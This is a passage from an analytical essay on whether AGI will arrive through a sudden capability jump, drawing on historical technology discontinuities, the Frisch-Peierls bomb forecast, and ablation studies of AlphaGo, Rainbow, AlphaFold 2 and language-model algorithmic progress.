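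One reader partly disagreed, arguing that automating all of a job as complicated as AI research may be worth far more than automating 90 or 99 percent of it, so there could be a threshold for how good continual learning has to be. This is the weak-link argument again, and it is compatible with Patel's forecast because continual learning could improve steadily while its value rose suddenly.

Greenblatt described how the leap could be very large. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ computer operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If an AI could learn as much as a person from the same experience and the same amount of computing, its developer could make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt took this as a reason to think that AI will not learn as efficiently as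 people early on. He expected developers to make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power, and to fully automate AI research before their AIs could learn as efficiently as the best humans.

Continual learning could improve gradually in at least two ways. First, models could keep notes. *When Memories Get Good* reports that models used to bring up their notes when they were irrelevant and that newer ones use them more successfully. It expects ordinary progress to make this kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Second, developers could keep changing the model's parameters. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this may be closer than people assume, which would shorten the path to AGI. One of the writers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replying to Patel, suggested that developers might add a round of training on recent work every week,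 and eventually every day, before they found a more elegant method.

Regular updates make it less likely that the ability to learn from experience will arrive suddenly, since a model updated once a week already learns a little this way. The main obstacle is that training on new material tends to damage a model's existing abilities. A method that removed this damage in one step could still make models learn much faster all at once, and those models would already be highly skilled.

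### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm and that no final piece will turn them into AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a learning method like that of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, will overtake them. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could then train a human-level AI. Once the method first seems relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of further research and two calendar years. By his account, *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects a sharp takeoff even if AI does nothing to improve itself.

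His main reason is that LLMs became useful early by imitating what people write, which also limits how capable they can become. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. He thinks anything that stopped such an AI from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. Few people would pay attention to it while it was worse than LLMs, so the method could improve for years and still seem to appear suddenly.

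Byrnes thinks the cortex's algorithm supplies most of human intelligence, which makes it closer to a "secret sauce" than to a "missing gear". He doubts that the brain's other components would add much to LLMs, because AI researchers already know about the useful ones.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes answers that good ideas sometimes take a long time to appear, as wheels on suitcases did. He adds that a hard problem can still have an elegant solution, and mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain research aids, like search engines. The mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list make that view hard to maintain, but they do not show that LLMs can run a company or that no better method exists.

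### Would a weaker version come first?

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the new method would come first. He expected someone to use a much less efficient version on a huge computer cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the early version with LLMs, making it part of the existing trend. And a simple idea can take years to develop. Greenblatt thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of work.

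Greenblatt also disputed the example of AlphaZero. He estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond the best one, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human playing ability. He expected AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power at the point where it matches the best humans. If that slower rate held throughout, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

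Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but thinks the bad versions may precede the good ones by only a few person-years of research. Gradualists such as Christiano argue that any easy source of large gains will be used up early, so something else must be holding progress back. Byrnes replies that this cannot be true of every ingredient. For progress to be gradual, some obstacle must take a long time to remove but still let the system do impressive things in the meantime, and he cannot see what it would be. Greenblatt suggests that this obstacle is efficiency. He thinks developers will need a long time to get from a system that uses 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain to one that uses the same amount.

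Another commenter argued that evolution works by small changes, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, but conceded that one of them might still supply most of the value. Someone else replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. This is a good reply if researchers copy the brain, but it is weaker if they add one idea at a time to systems that already work, as LLM developers have mostly done.

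Byrnes had not changed his mind by July 2026, when he added a note to his post. He argued that describing LLM progress as a long series of small improvements is somewhat misleading, and that to the extent it is true, the reason is that LLMs depend on data and computing power in a way that brain-like AI would not. Because LLMs have kept improving, a new method now has to surpass much stronger systems before anyone notices it, which gives it more time to develop unseen. But its jump above the best existing AI would also be smaller than if LLMs had stopped improving in 2025.

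## How often has technology jumped when its parts came together?

Christiano expects weak versions of AGI to arrive early enough to matter, while Byrnes expects them to be too poor or too short-lived for most people to notice. Either could have happened with older technologies, many of which left records that researchers can measure. AI Impacts spent several years searching those records for jumps, and Grace summarized the results in April 2020.

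### What AI Impacts found

The researchers studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the span of bridges to the firing rate of guns. In 20 of the trends, they found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. They found 88 of these jumps, including 39 equal to at least a century of earlier progress. Many of the jumps came from short or erratic records, in which a surprising new point means little, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events caused clear jumps of more than a hundred years.

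| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First in a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Land technology extended across an ocean |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A much faster cable |
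| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Range put ahead of accuracy |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory, valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering weapons | About 500 | Rocket range reached the width of the ocean |
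| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

Few of these jumps seem to have come from adding a last part to a system that did nothing without it. Four of the ten were in speed across the Atlantic, where a technology that had been improving elsewhere suddenly became eligible for the record. A jump could also be narrow. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was inaccurate, fired a small shell and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

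Grace also wondered whether progress is smoother in technologies that depend on more parts, which would make sense if gains and setbacks in different parts average out. Fuel's energy density might then be jumpier than engine power, and engine power jumpier than car speed. But the eight trends in basic physics, which should depend on fewer parts, were not especially jumpy. She left the question open, so the investigation gives no separate base rate for jumps that come from combining parts.

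An average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump of any kind in a given year, or about 2 percent over twenty years. But these jumps supplied about 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. The second figure is the better base rate for estimating whether AI will reach AGI in a jump, because AI could make a century's worth of ordinary progress in a few years.

Even 14 percent is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions, some by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound, although it may have missed some jumps in trends it followed only for limited periods.

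The frequency of jumps also depends on what is measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked a product feature that was desirable but not the main reason for making the product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. If AI follows the same pattern, its scores on narrow tests will jump more often than its overall usefulness. Some famous inventions caused no jump that AI Impacts could find. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

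Grace nevertheless concluded that jumps are more common than she had thought. When AI Impacts argued earlier that AGI was unlikely to bring a large discontinuity, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and called the base rate extremely low. The later count weakens that base-rate argument, but not AI Impacts' answers to particular arguments about AGI. Jumps also tended to come with faster growth. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this count quickly and wanted someone to check it, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a warning that more fast progress was coming.

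### Guns and aircraft

Martin argued that most technologies improve smoothly because nearly all of them combine many small inventions and usually work fairly well with a few of those missing. A single invention may quickly go from useless to useful, but the technology as a whole improves gradually. He gave guns as an example of this pattern but allowed two exceptions. In a neglected field, a few people can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, which is mainly how he explained powered flight. And some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, cannot work at all until every piece is in place.

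The arquebus, an early gun of the fifteenth century, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower and much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed. Martin gives no measurements, and AI Impacts tested only one step in this history. It chose breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear, because they seemed likely to have caused a jump in the rate of fire. AI Impacts found that other guns of the time already fired about as fast. This is weak evidence for smooth progress, because AI Impacts did not look at accuracy or cost. The Paris Gun also shows that one feature of guns could improve suddenly when an army was willing to sacrifice the others. Still, Martin's explanation is plausible here, because a mediocre gun was worth having and an army could use crossbows wherever its guns were weak.

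He credits the Wright brothers with rapid advances in wing design, engine weight and control. He thinks they could get so far ahead because very few people were working on the problem and because there are few stages between being unable to fly and flying. Both points help explain why a machine flew in 1903 when earlier ones had not. But hardly anything else jumped that year. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. Grace calculates that even if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. The actual first aircraft flew a few hundred feet, and it took 16 more years to produce one that broke the Atlantic record.

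The Wrights therefore supplied missing parts, but the result was a prototype of little practical use. Christiano argued in 2021 that the Flyer had to get much better before it was important, that aviation became more like an industry along the way, and that few people had worked on flight because the first aircraft would be worth so little. Yudkowsky answered that nobody at the time could have got far in predicting the Flyer by studying earlier vehicles and the industries that used them. Both may be right, since an invention can be hard to foresee and still take years to matter.

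Martin did not expect AGI to benefit from neglect in this way. People who think AGI is possible usually think it will be enormously valuable, so developers should already be looking for weaker versions to sell. Nuclear weapons are therefore the remaining precedent for a jump.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and excluding development. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton.

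These prices seem to fit the theory that people invest in a technology as soon as it is worth the money, which would prevent sudden bargains. But Grace (2015) points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that the history does not fit. A few years earlier, even physicists did not generally think such weapons were possible, so nobody had rejected the investment as not worth the money. Once governments took the possibility seriously, they spent a significant share of national income on it.

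Martin's explanation is that a bomb needs many breakthroughs at once. He says that with uranium centrifuges but without the algorithms to simulate an implosion, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, would have been left with some mostly useless metal. His details are wrong. The project enriched its uranium by other methods, and mathematicians did not develop the algorithms he names until after the war. The Hiroshima bomb worked by firing one piece of uranium into another, so it needed no implosion. Fewer parts had to come together than Martin supposed, but he is right that they were useless separately, since a bomb with half the necessary uranium would not have produced a nuclear explosion.

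AI Impacts thinks the jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, not directly because of the chain reaction. The chain reaction can explain why the change was abrupt, since there is no explosion below a certain amount of uranium. A missing gear in AI would likewise explain why a jump was sudden, but the size of the jump would depend on what the completed system could do.

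### Forecasting the bomb

In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element would work. The discovery in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split supplied a candidate, and experiments in 1939 showed that each split released more than one neutron. But natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for an explosion.

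In early 1940, Frisch and Peierls, in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, worked out what a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form, would do. They were refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, and nobody had yet separated enough of the material to test. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Splitting one uranium atom releases about 200 million electron volts. At that rate, a kilogram of uranium-235 could release as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT.
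2. Each split releases about 2.3 neutrons, more than enough to keep the reaction going if most of them hit other atoms.
3. Neutrons escape through the surface of the lump, and a larger sphere loses a smaller share of them. Above a critical radius, which they put at 2.1 centimeters, the number of neutrons grows.
4. In uranium-235, fast neutrons can split atoms without first slowing down, so the number of neutrons would multiply by about 2.7 every four billionths of a second. At that speed, one neutron could lead to the splitting of every atom in a kilogram in less than a quarter of a microsecond, if the lump held together.

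Frisch and Peierls could also see why cruder bombs would be weak. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second for each such multiplication, so it would blow itself apart after releasing only about as much energy as ordinary explosives. They expected a 5-kilogram bomb to equal several thousand tons of dynamite, but a 1-kilogram bomb to release about 500 times less energy. A sphere slightly below the critical size would be harmless. Measurements and theory gave them a reason to expect a threshold without assuming a jump, which is the kind of independent reason Martin wanted for AGI.

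Frisch and Peierls got some numbers badly wrong. They put the critical mass at about 600 grams because they overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms. They also wrote that separating enough uranium would take several months in the most favorable circumstances, but the first bombs were more than five years away. Their forecast still held because these errors affected the cost and the date more than the result. They had noted that a larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build, and they described how to find that size safely by testing gradually larger spheres and counting the neutrons that came out.

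Frisch and Peierls noted that all the theoretical data they had used were public, so German scientists might be building the same weapon. But they thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet realized what pure uranium-235 would do. A jump can therefore be predictable from published facts even when almost every expert fails to predict it.

### Do ships and bridges tell us anything about AGI?

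In the discussions that followed the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate in 2021, Rob Bensinger questioned why any of this history should matter. He imagined one universe where researchers could find an algorithm that reasons about science as well as a person does without huge amounts of computing power, and another where no such algorithm exists. He saw no reason why ships, bridges or explosives should have improved more suddenly in the first universe than in the second.

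Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a regularity across many fields probably has some cause, even if nobody knows what it is. If one technology in twenty has had a sudden, large effect, Shah would start with a probability of about 5 percent for the next one and adjust it as he learned more. He compared this to a randomly generated claim that a woman named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. The chance is below 10 percent if we know nothing about Alice, but much higher if she runs a haunted house every Halloween. For nuclear weapons, the equivalent evidence would have been that they used entirely new physics. Shah knew of nothing comparable about AI, and saw no reason to think that a human brain is a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

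Bensinger thought the relevant detail was already known, because general intelligence had taken over the world once before, in humans. He compared starting from the average technology to walking into a bookstore and worrying that most stores don't sell books. He didn't object to someone giving a 25 percent chance to a world like the one Yudkowsky expects, but he was puzzled by how anyone could get down to 5 percent just by observing that AI is a competitive industry.

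Richard Ngo suggested, as a compromise, that the history of technology may reveal little about intelligence but does contain evidence about the people who search for inventions. If great leaps of insight are rare, he argued, AGI is more likely to be developed without one. Bensinger replied, using the example of nuclear weapons, that the rarity of great insights is almost no evidence of how powerful an invention will be. That is true of an invention's eventual power, but Christiano and Yudkowsky already agree that AGI will become extremely powerful. They disagree about how far the first version will surpass the AI before it, and the habits of inventors are relevant to that question.

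Ajeya Cotra, another participant, summarized Christiano as saying that new things first appear in small, poor versions, like the Wright Flyer, and have a big impact only after much more investment. Bensinger agreed that the first AGI will be poor compared with later AGI, but he knew of no law that would make it unimpressive compared with AI that is not yet general. The earliest nuclear weapons support his point, since each could destroy a city. Shah answered that AGI might be more like a conventional bomb that is merely bigger than the last, and nobody would expect anything special to happen the first time such a bomb could demolish a football stadium.

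Christiano relied less on prototypes than on the size of the industry. He argued that valuable inventions generally take a lot of work, and that bigger rewards attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers could therefore lead the world in aviation when almost nobody was paying for it, but a small group is much less likely to leap ahead in a field as crowded as AI or semiconductors. He therefore predicted that AI progress would become less jumpy as the field grew. In 2021 he said that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever innovation that helped as much as quadrupling spending on computing power, and that the gain needed to surprise him was shrinking.

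He admitted that the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, was evidence against his view. He read the 2017 paper that introduced it as showing that it needed only a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of earlier systems to translate equally well. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size. He also doubted that a bigger industry searches much more thoroughly for improvements, because core research teams often stop benefiting from extra people once they have around 50.

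Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as a question AI Impacts had not answered. Progress was smoother in measures close to a product's main purpose. Engineers presumably work hardest on those, so this gives Christiano's view some support. But physicists had studied superconductors for about 75 years and still did not foresee the jump of 1987, which is a reason not to rely on this evidence too much.

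## What happens when AI components or skills are combined in experiments?

AI researchers can quite easily remove a component from a finished system and measure how much worse it performs, a test that is impossible with a historical project like the Manhattan Project. This is called an ablation. If researchers also test the components separately, they can check whether combining them produces a gain beyond their individual effects.

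For two components, A and B, the check requires four scores: one with neither, one with A alone, one with B alone and one with both. If adding both raises the score by more than the sum of the separate gains, A and B are complements. If it raises the score by less, they overlap, perhaps because they do much the same job.

### AlphaGo

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about why AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured how well AlphaGo played with some components missing. AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, and three components guide the search. A policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, suggests promising moves. A value network estimates who will win from a position. Rollouts estimate the same thing by quickly playing the game to its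 end, using a much simpler method to choose moves.

The table gives each version's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A player rated 230 points above an opponent should win 79 percent of their games. Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the comparison, was rated 1,929.

| Components | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
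| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network, with no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts | 1,457 |

Each component alone was weaker than Crazy Stone, but every pair was stronger. Adding two components together did not consistently gain more than the sum of their separate gains. Starting from rollouts alone, the policy network added 959 points and the value network added 620, a total of 1,579, but adding both gained only 1,433. Starting from the value network alone, the policy network added 522 points and rollouts added 422, a total of 944, but adding both gained 1,235. So the policy network and rollouts complemented each other, while the policy and value networks overlapped slightly.

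Whether the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains also depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Compared with rollouts alone, adding the policy network multiplies the odds by about 250, adding the value network by about 35, and adding both by about 3,800. The combined gain is therefore far larger than the sum when measured in odds, but slightly smaller when measured in Elo points, because adding the two Elo gains would multiply the odds by about 8,900.

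None of the three components was necessary for AlphaGo to work. The policy network made the most difference when added last, raising the rating by 813 points, but AlphaGo was already better than Crazy Stone without it. That version still had a crude policy that suggested moves based on small patterns of stones, so the 813 points measure the gain from replacing it with a better one.

Some networks that played better on their own made AlphaGo weaker, so a forecaster who had seen only their solo results would have chosen the wrong ones. Silver and colleagues trained a second policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and it beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. But AlphaGo played better with the original, which had learned from human games, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The researchers also tested a more accurate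 version of the policy network, which won 69 percent of its games against the standard one when neither used search. Inside AlphaGo it won only 5 percent, because it took more than ten times as long to evaluate each position.

Hardware mattered about as much as any of the components. At two seconds per move, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181 with one graphics processor, 2,738 with two and 2,890 with eight. Adding the second processor raised the rating more than adding the value network to the other two components did.

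Earlier Go programs already had search, rollouts and simple ways to predict good moves, and researchers had tried simpler value functions. DeepMind greatly improved several of these parts at once and ran them on powerful hardware. The resulting program was the first to beat a professional in an even game on a full-sized board, which people had thought was at least ten years away. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a jump may require little new technology. But crude versions of the parts came first, as Christiano would expect, and programs using them already played at a strong amateur level.

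### Rainbow

DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from screen images. Researchers later published many separate improvements to it. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of them and tested the result on 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and an average human expert scores 100 percent, DQN's median score across the games was 79 percent and the combined agent's was 223 percent.

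| Improvement | What it does | DQN's score with it | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Corrects overestimates of future reward | 117% | Little change |
| Prioritized replay | Revisits the most informative experiences more often | 140% (with double Q-learning) | Large drop |
| Dueling network | Rates the situation separately from each action | 151% (with double Q-learning) | No significant change |
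| Multi-step learning | Learns from several steps of reward at a time | No comparable score | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the range of possible rewards | 164% | Falls behind after 40 million frames |
| Noisy networks | Explores by adding adjustable randomness | 118% | Lower median, but some games improve |

Rainbow clearly outscored all the earlier programs that Hessel and colleagues compared it with. It also learned much faster, matching DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of play in a full run of 200 million. But its improvement over DQN was smaller than the sum of its components' separate gains. If we count only what prioritized replay and the dueling network each added to double Q-learning, the gains from the five improvements with comparable scores add up to 219 points. That total would have raised DQN's median score to 298 percent, well above the 223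 percent that Rainbow achieved with a sixth improvement as well. This comparison is rough because medians do not add up exactly and some of the scores came from earlier papers.

Double Q-learning illustrates why the total fell short. It raised DQN's score by 38 points, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Hessel and colleagues suggest that Rainbow did not need it because Rainbow's version of distributional learning could not predict a total reward above 10. This limit happened to prevent the overestimates that double Q-learning corrects.

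*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such improvements as often complementary because they fix different faults. Economists use the word more strictly, for things that make each other more valuable, and improvements that fix different faults may not do that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also mentions work from 2021 in which researchers retested Rainbow on smaller problems and found that its components interacted differently. An interaction measured on one set of tasks may therefore not hold for another.

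### AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2 as a system that shocked specialists because only its makers knew how to combine the pieces. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported its results in a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes. AlphaFold 2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

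Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold2 research before publication, estimated in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six years to match it, while a friend had guessed two years. AlQuraishi thought the system contained enough new ideas for six or seven solid papers, and he was particularly impressed by how well they worked together. Another group had independently developed one of the ideas and published it separately.

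The individual components look less dramatic in the ablations. Jumper and colleagues found that many mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. For example, it has two ways to make its estimates of the distances between parts of a protein consistent with one another. Either worked well alone, and using both was more accurate. AlQuraishi was astonished that removing the component that processes the protein in three dimensions had almost no effect, as long as the system could still feed its predictions back through the network to refine them.

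Such results can be misleading when two parts do the same job. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with related ones that it finds in several databases. When Jumper and colleagues removed one large database, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Removing another lowered it by 0.7 points. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, because each database had largely made up for the loss of the other. A researcher who removed only one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much. Starting with neither, adding one of them raises accuracy by more than 5 points, and then adding the other raises it by less than 1.

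Most of that loss came from a few proteins. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins, but for some it fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 needs about 30 related sequences to find roughly the right shape, and more than 100 help very little. A component can therefore add almost nothing on most tasks and still be nearly essential on a few.

AlphaFold 2 shows that combining many good ideas can move the world's best system years ahead of its field, which is a problem for Christiano's claim that only lagging projects improve this way. He could still reply that few groups were investing heavily in protein structure prediction. The ablations offer little support for a missing gear, because the system still worked well without parts that looked central.

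### Where did the efficiency of language models come from?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to study progress across a whole field. Other researchers had estimated that, because of better algorithms, training a language model to a given level of performance took about 1/22,000 as much computing power in 2023 as in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which innovations were responsible and whether their effects multiplied.

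They began with a small modern transformer and replaced one feature at a time with an older equivalent. Most features mattered little. The modern way of representing the order of words made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function, which controls how each artificial neuron responds, made it 1.17 times as efficient. The largest single gain, 1.87 times, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals.

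Gundlach and colleagues then reversed four innovations together. If the innovations' separate effects multiplied, the modern transformer would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the Model T because everything around it has changed.

Reversing all four innovations hurt less than the separate removals suggested, which is what happens when parts depend on one another. With AlphaFold 2's databases, by contrast, removing both hurt more than the separate removals suggested, so they were substitutes. Changing the rescaling alone caused a 1.87-fold loss, larger than the 1.33-fold loss from reversing all four innovations. If both figures are right, a transformer with the other three innovations but the old rescaling would be worse than one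 with none of the four, and adding the new rescaling last would bring a larger gain than all four innovations bring together.

But the two figures come from different methods. The 1.87 comes from individual training runs, while the 1.33 comes from trend lines fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual runs for the combined comparison too, the older transformer was 2.7 times less efficient, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55 and removes the paradox. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and measured a gain of 7.9 times where multiplication predicted 21.7. But this comparison includes the same four innovations, so it is not independent evidence. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that gains multiply, but it is weak evidence that language models contain anything like a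 missing gear.

### Algorithms and computing power

Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations at small scale and used published estimates for those they could not test. Together, these explained a gain of less than 100 times. They concluded that most of the remaining progress came from innovations that help more as models get larger. The most important was the move from LSTMs to transformers.

As a model trains with more computing power, C, its prediction error falls toward a minimum that no model can beat. The error above that minimum is roughly A × C^(−α), where A and α are constants and a larger α means faster improvement. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, so the transformer's efficiency advantage nearly doubles each time computing power grows tenfold. The advantage was about 8-fold in small experiments. Extrapolating the trend gives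 about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and more than 300-fold at 2023 budgets.

The transformer and computing power were therefore complements, and Ngo's argument about late ideas applies to them. If researchers had discovered the transformer in 2023, with 2023 hardware, it would have caused a much larger jump than it did in 2017. By this calculation, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the progress they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They conclude that algorithmic progress has been less smooth than the usual trend lines suggest, with long periods of small refinements and rare large changes.

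These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models had by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023. When they changed the difference between the two values of α by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two large innovations still accounted for most of the progress in every case, so that conclusion is more robust than the total.

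If gains depend on scale, researchers may also overlook an important innovation, because a method that is hundreds of times better at large scale may look only slightly better, or even worse, in a small experiment. Finding out requires a large, expensive training run. This makes a jump harder to predict from cheap tests, but developers who increase their computing power gradually will see the advantage grow.

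A forecaster can also find rapid algorithmic progress or none in the same series of models, depending on the baseline. Suppose developers add a feature that makes every transformer twice as efficient, and then keep increasing computing power. Their models' efficiency seems to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what these results imply for AI that automates AI research. In an extreme version of scale dependence, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power. A sudden leap in the quality of algorithms would then produce no equal leap in capability until developers had more chips. But the paper also offers another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected computing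 power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for and find a different kind.

### Skills inside one model

A single neural network can also combine skills it has learned. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this with small image generators in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each picture showed one circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered four of the eight possible combinations, which together included both shapes, both colors and both sizes. The researchers then asked the model for the combinations it had never seen.

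The model learned the combinations in order of their distance from the training pictures. By about the 20th pass through the training data, it was learning to draw unseen combinations that differed from a training picture in one respect. The small blue triangle differed from every training picture in at least two respects. The model learned to draw it rather suddenly, at around the 40th pass.

The model had to get shape, color and size all right. It learned roughly the right shapes and sizes early on, but failed because it kept drawing small triangles in red, the more common color in its training pictures. Progress looked smooth when Okawa and colleagues averaged the scores for the three properties, but the ability seemed to appear all at once when they multiplied the scores, as the product rule does.

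They used a simple model to show how combinations sharpen progress. Suppose a task needs n skills, and the chance of learning each one is p per time step. The chance of having all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p at 10 percent, the chance of having one particular skill after 10 steps is 65 percent, but the chance of having all five needed for a larger task is only 12 percent. That chance rises to 52 percent after 20 steps and 81 percent after 30. Success on tasks that need many skills therefore comes late but then increases quickly.

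However, they do not come much later. The model has an even chance of having one skill after 7 steps, all ten skills after 26 steps and all hundred after 48 steps. A model that keeps learning basic skills might therefore become able to do many complicated tasks within a fairly short period. Okawa and colleagues call this an explosion of capabilities. But their formula assumes that the model learns every skill independently, never forgets one and can combine skills as soon as it has them.

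The last assumption failed in one of their own experiments. They chose four training pictures in which the only small triangle was blue and the only large triangle was red. The model learned to associate certain combinations of instructions with small triangles, and drew triangles when it should have drawn circles. More training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes made the model lose abilities it already had. The training pictures included every shape, color and size, but the model had not learned to treat these properties as separate.

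Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar pattern with photographs of faces, but they warn against applying their results directly to large models. They also measured how suddenly abilities appear by counting passes through the training data, and someone who sees only finished models might miss a jump between two passes. Such a jump would matter more if one developer stopped training just before an ability appeared and the next developer did not.

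### Is the jump in the ability or in the score?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. If this is right, developers may get jumps in capability by making a model larger, without adding any new component.

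Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the models. If a test gives credit only when every step is right, a smaller improvement on each step can produce a large jump in the score. On a ten-step task, raising accuracy on each step from 80 to 95 percent raises the success rate from 11 to 60 percent. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic based on how close its answers were, its improvement with size looked much smoother.

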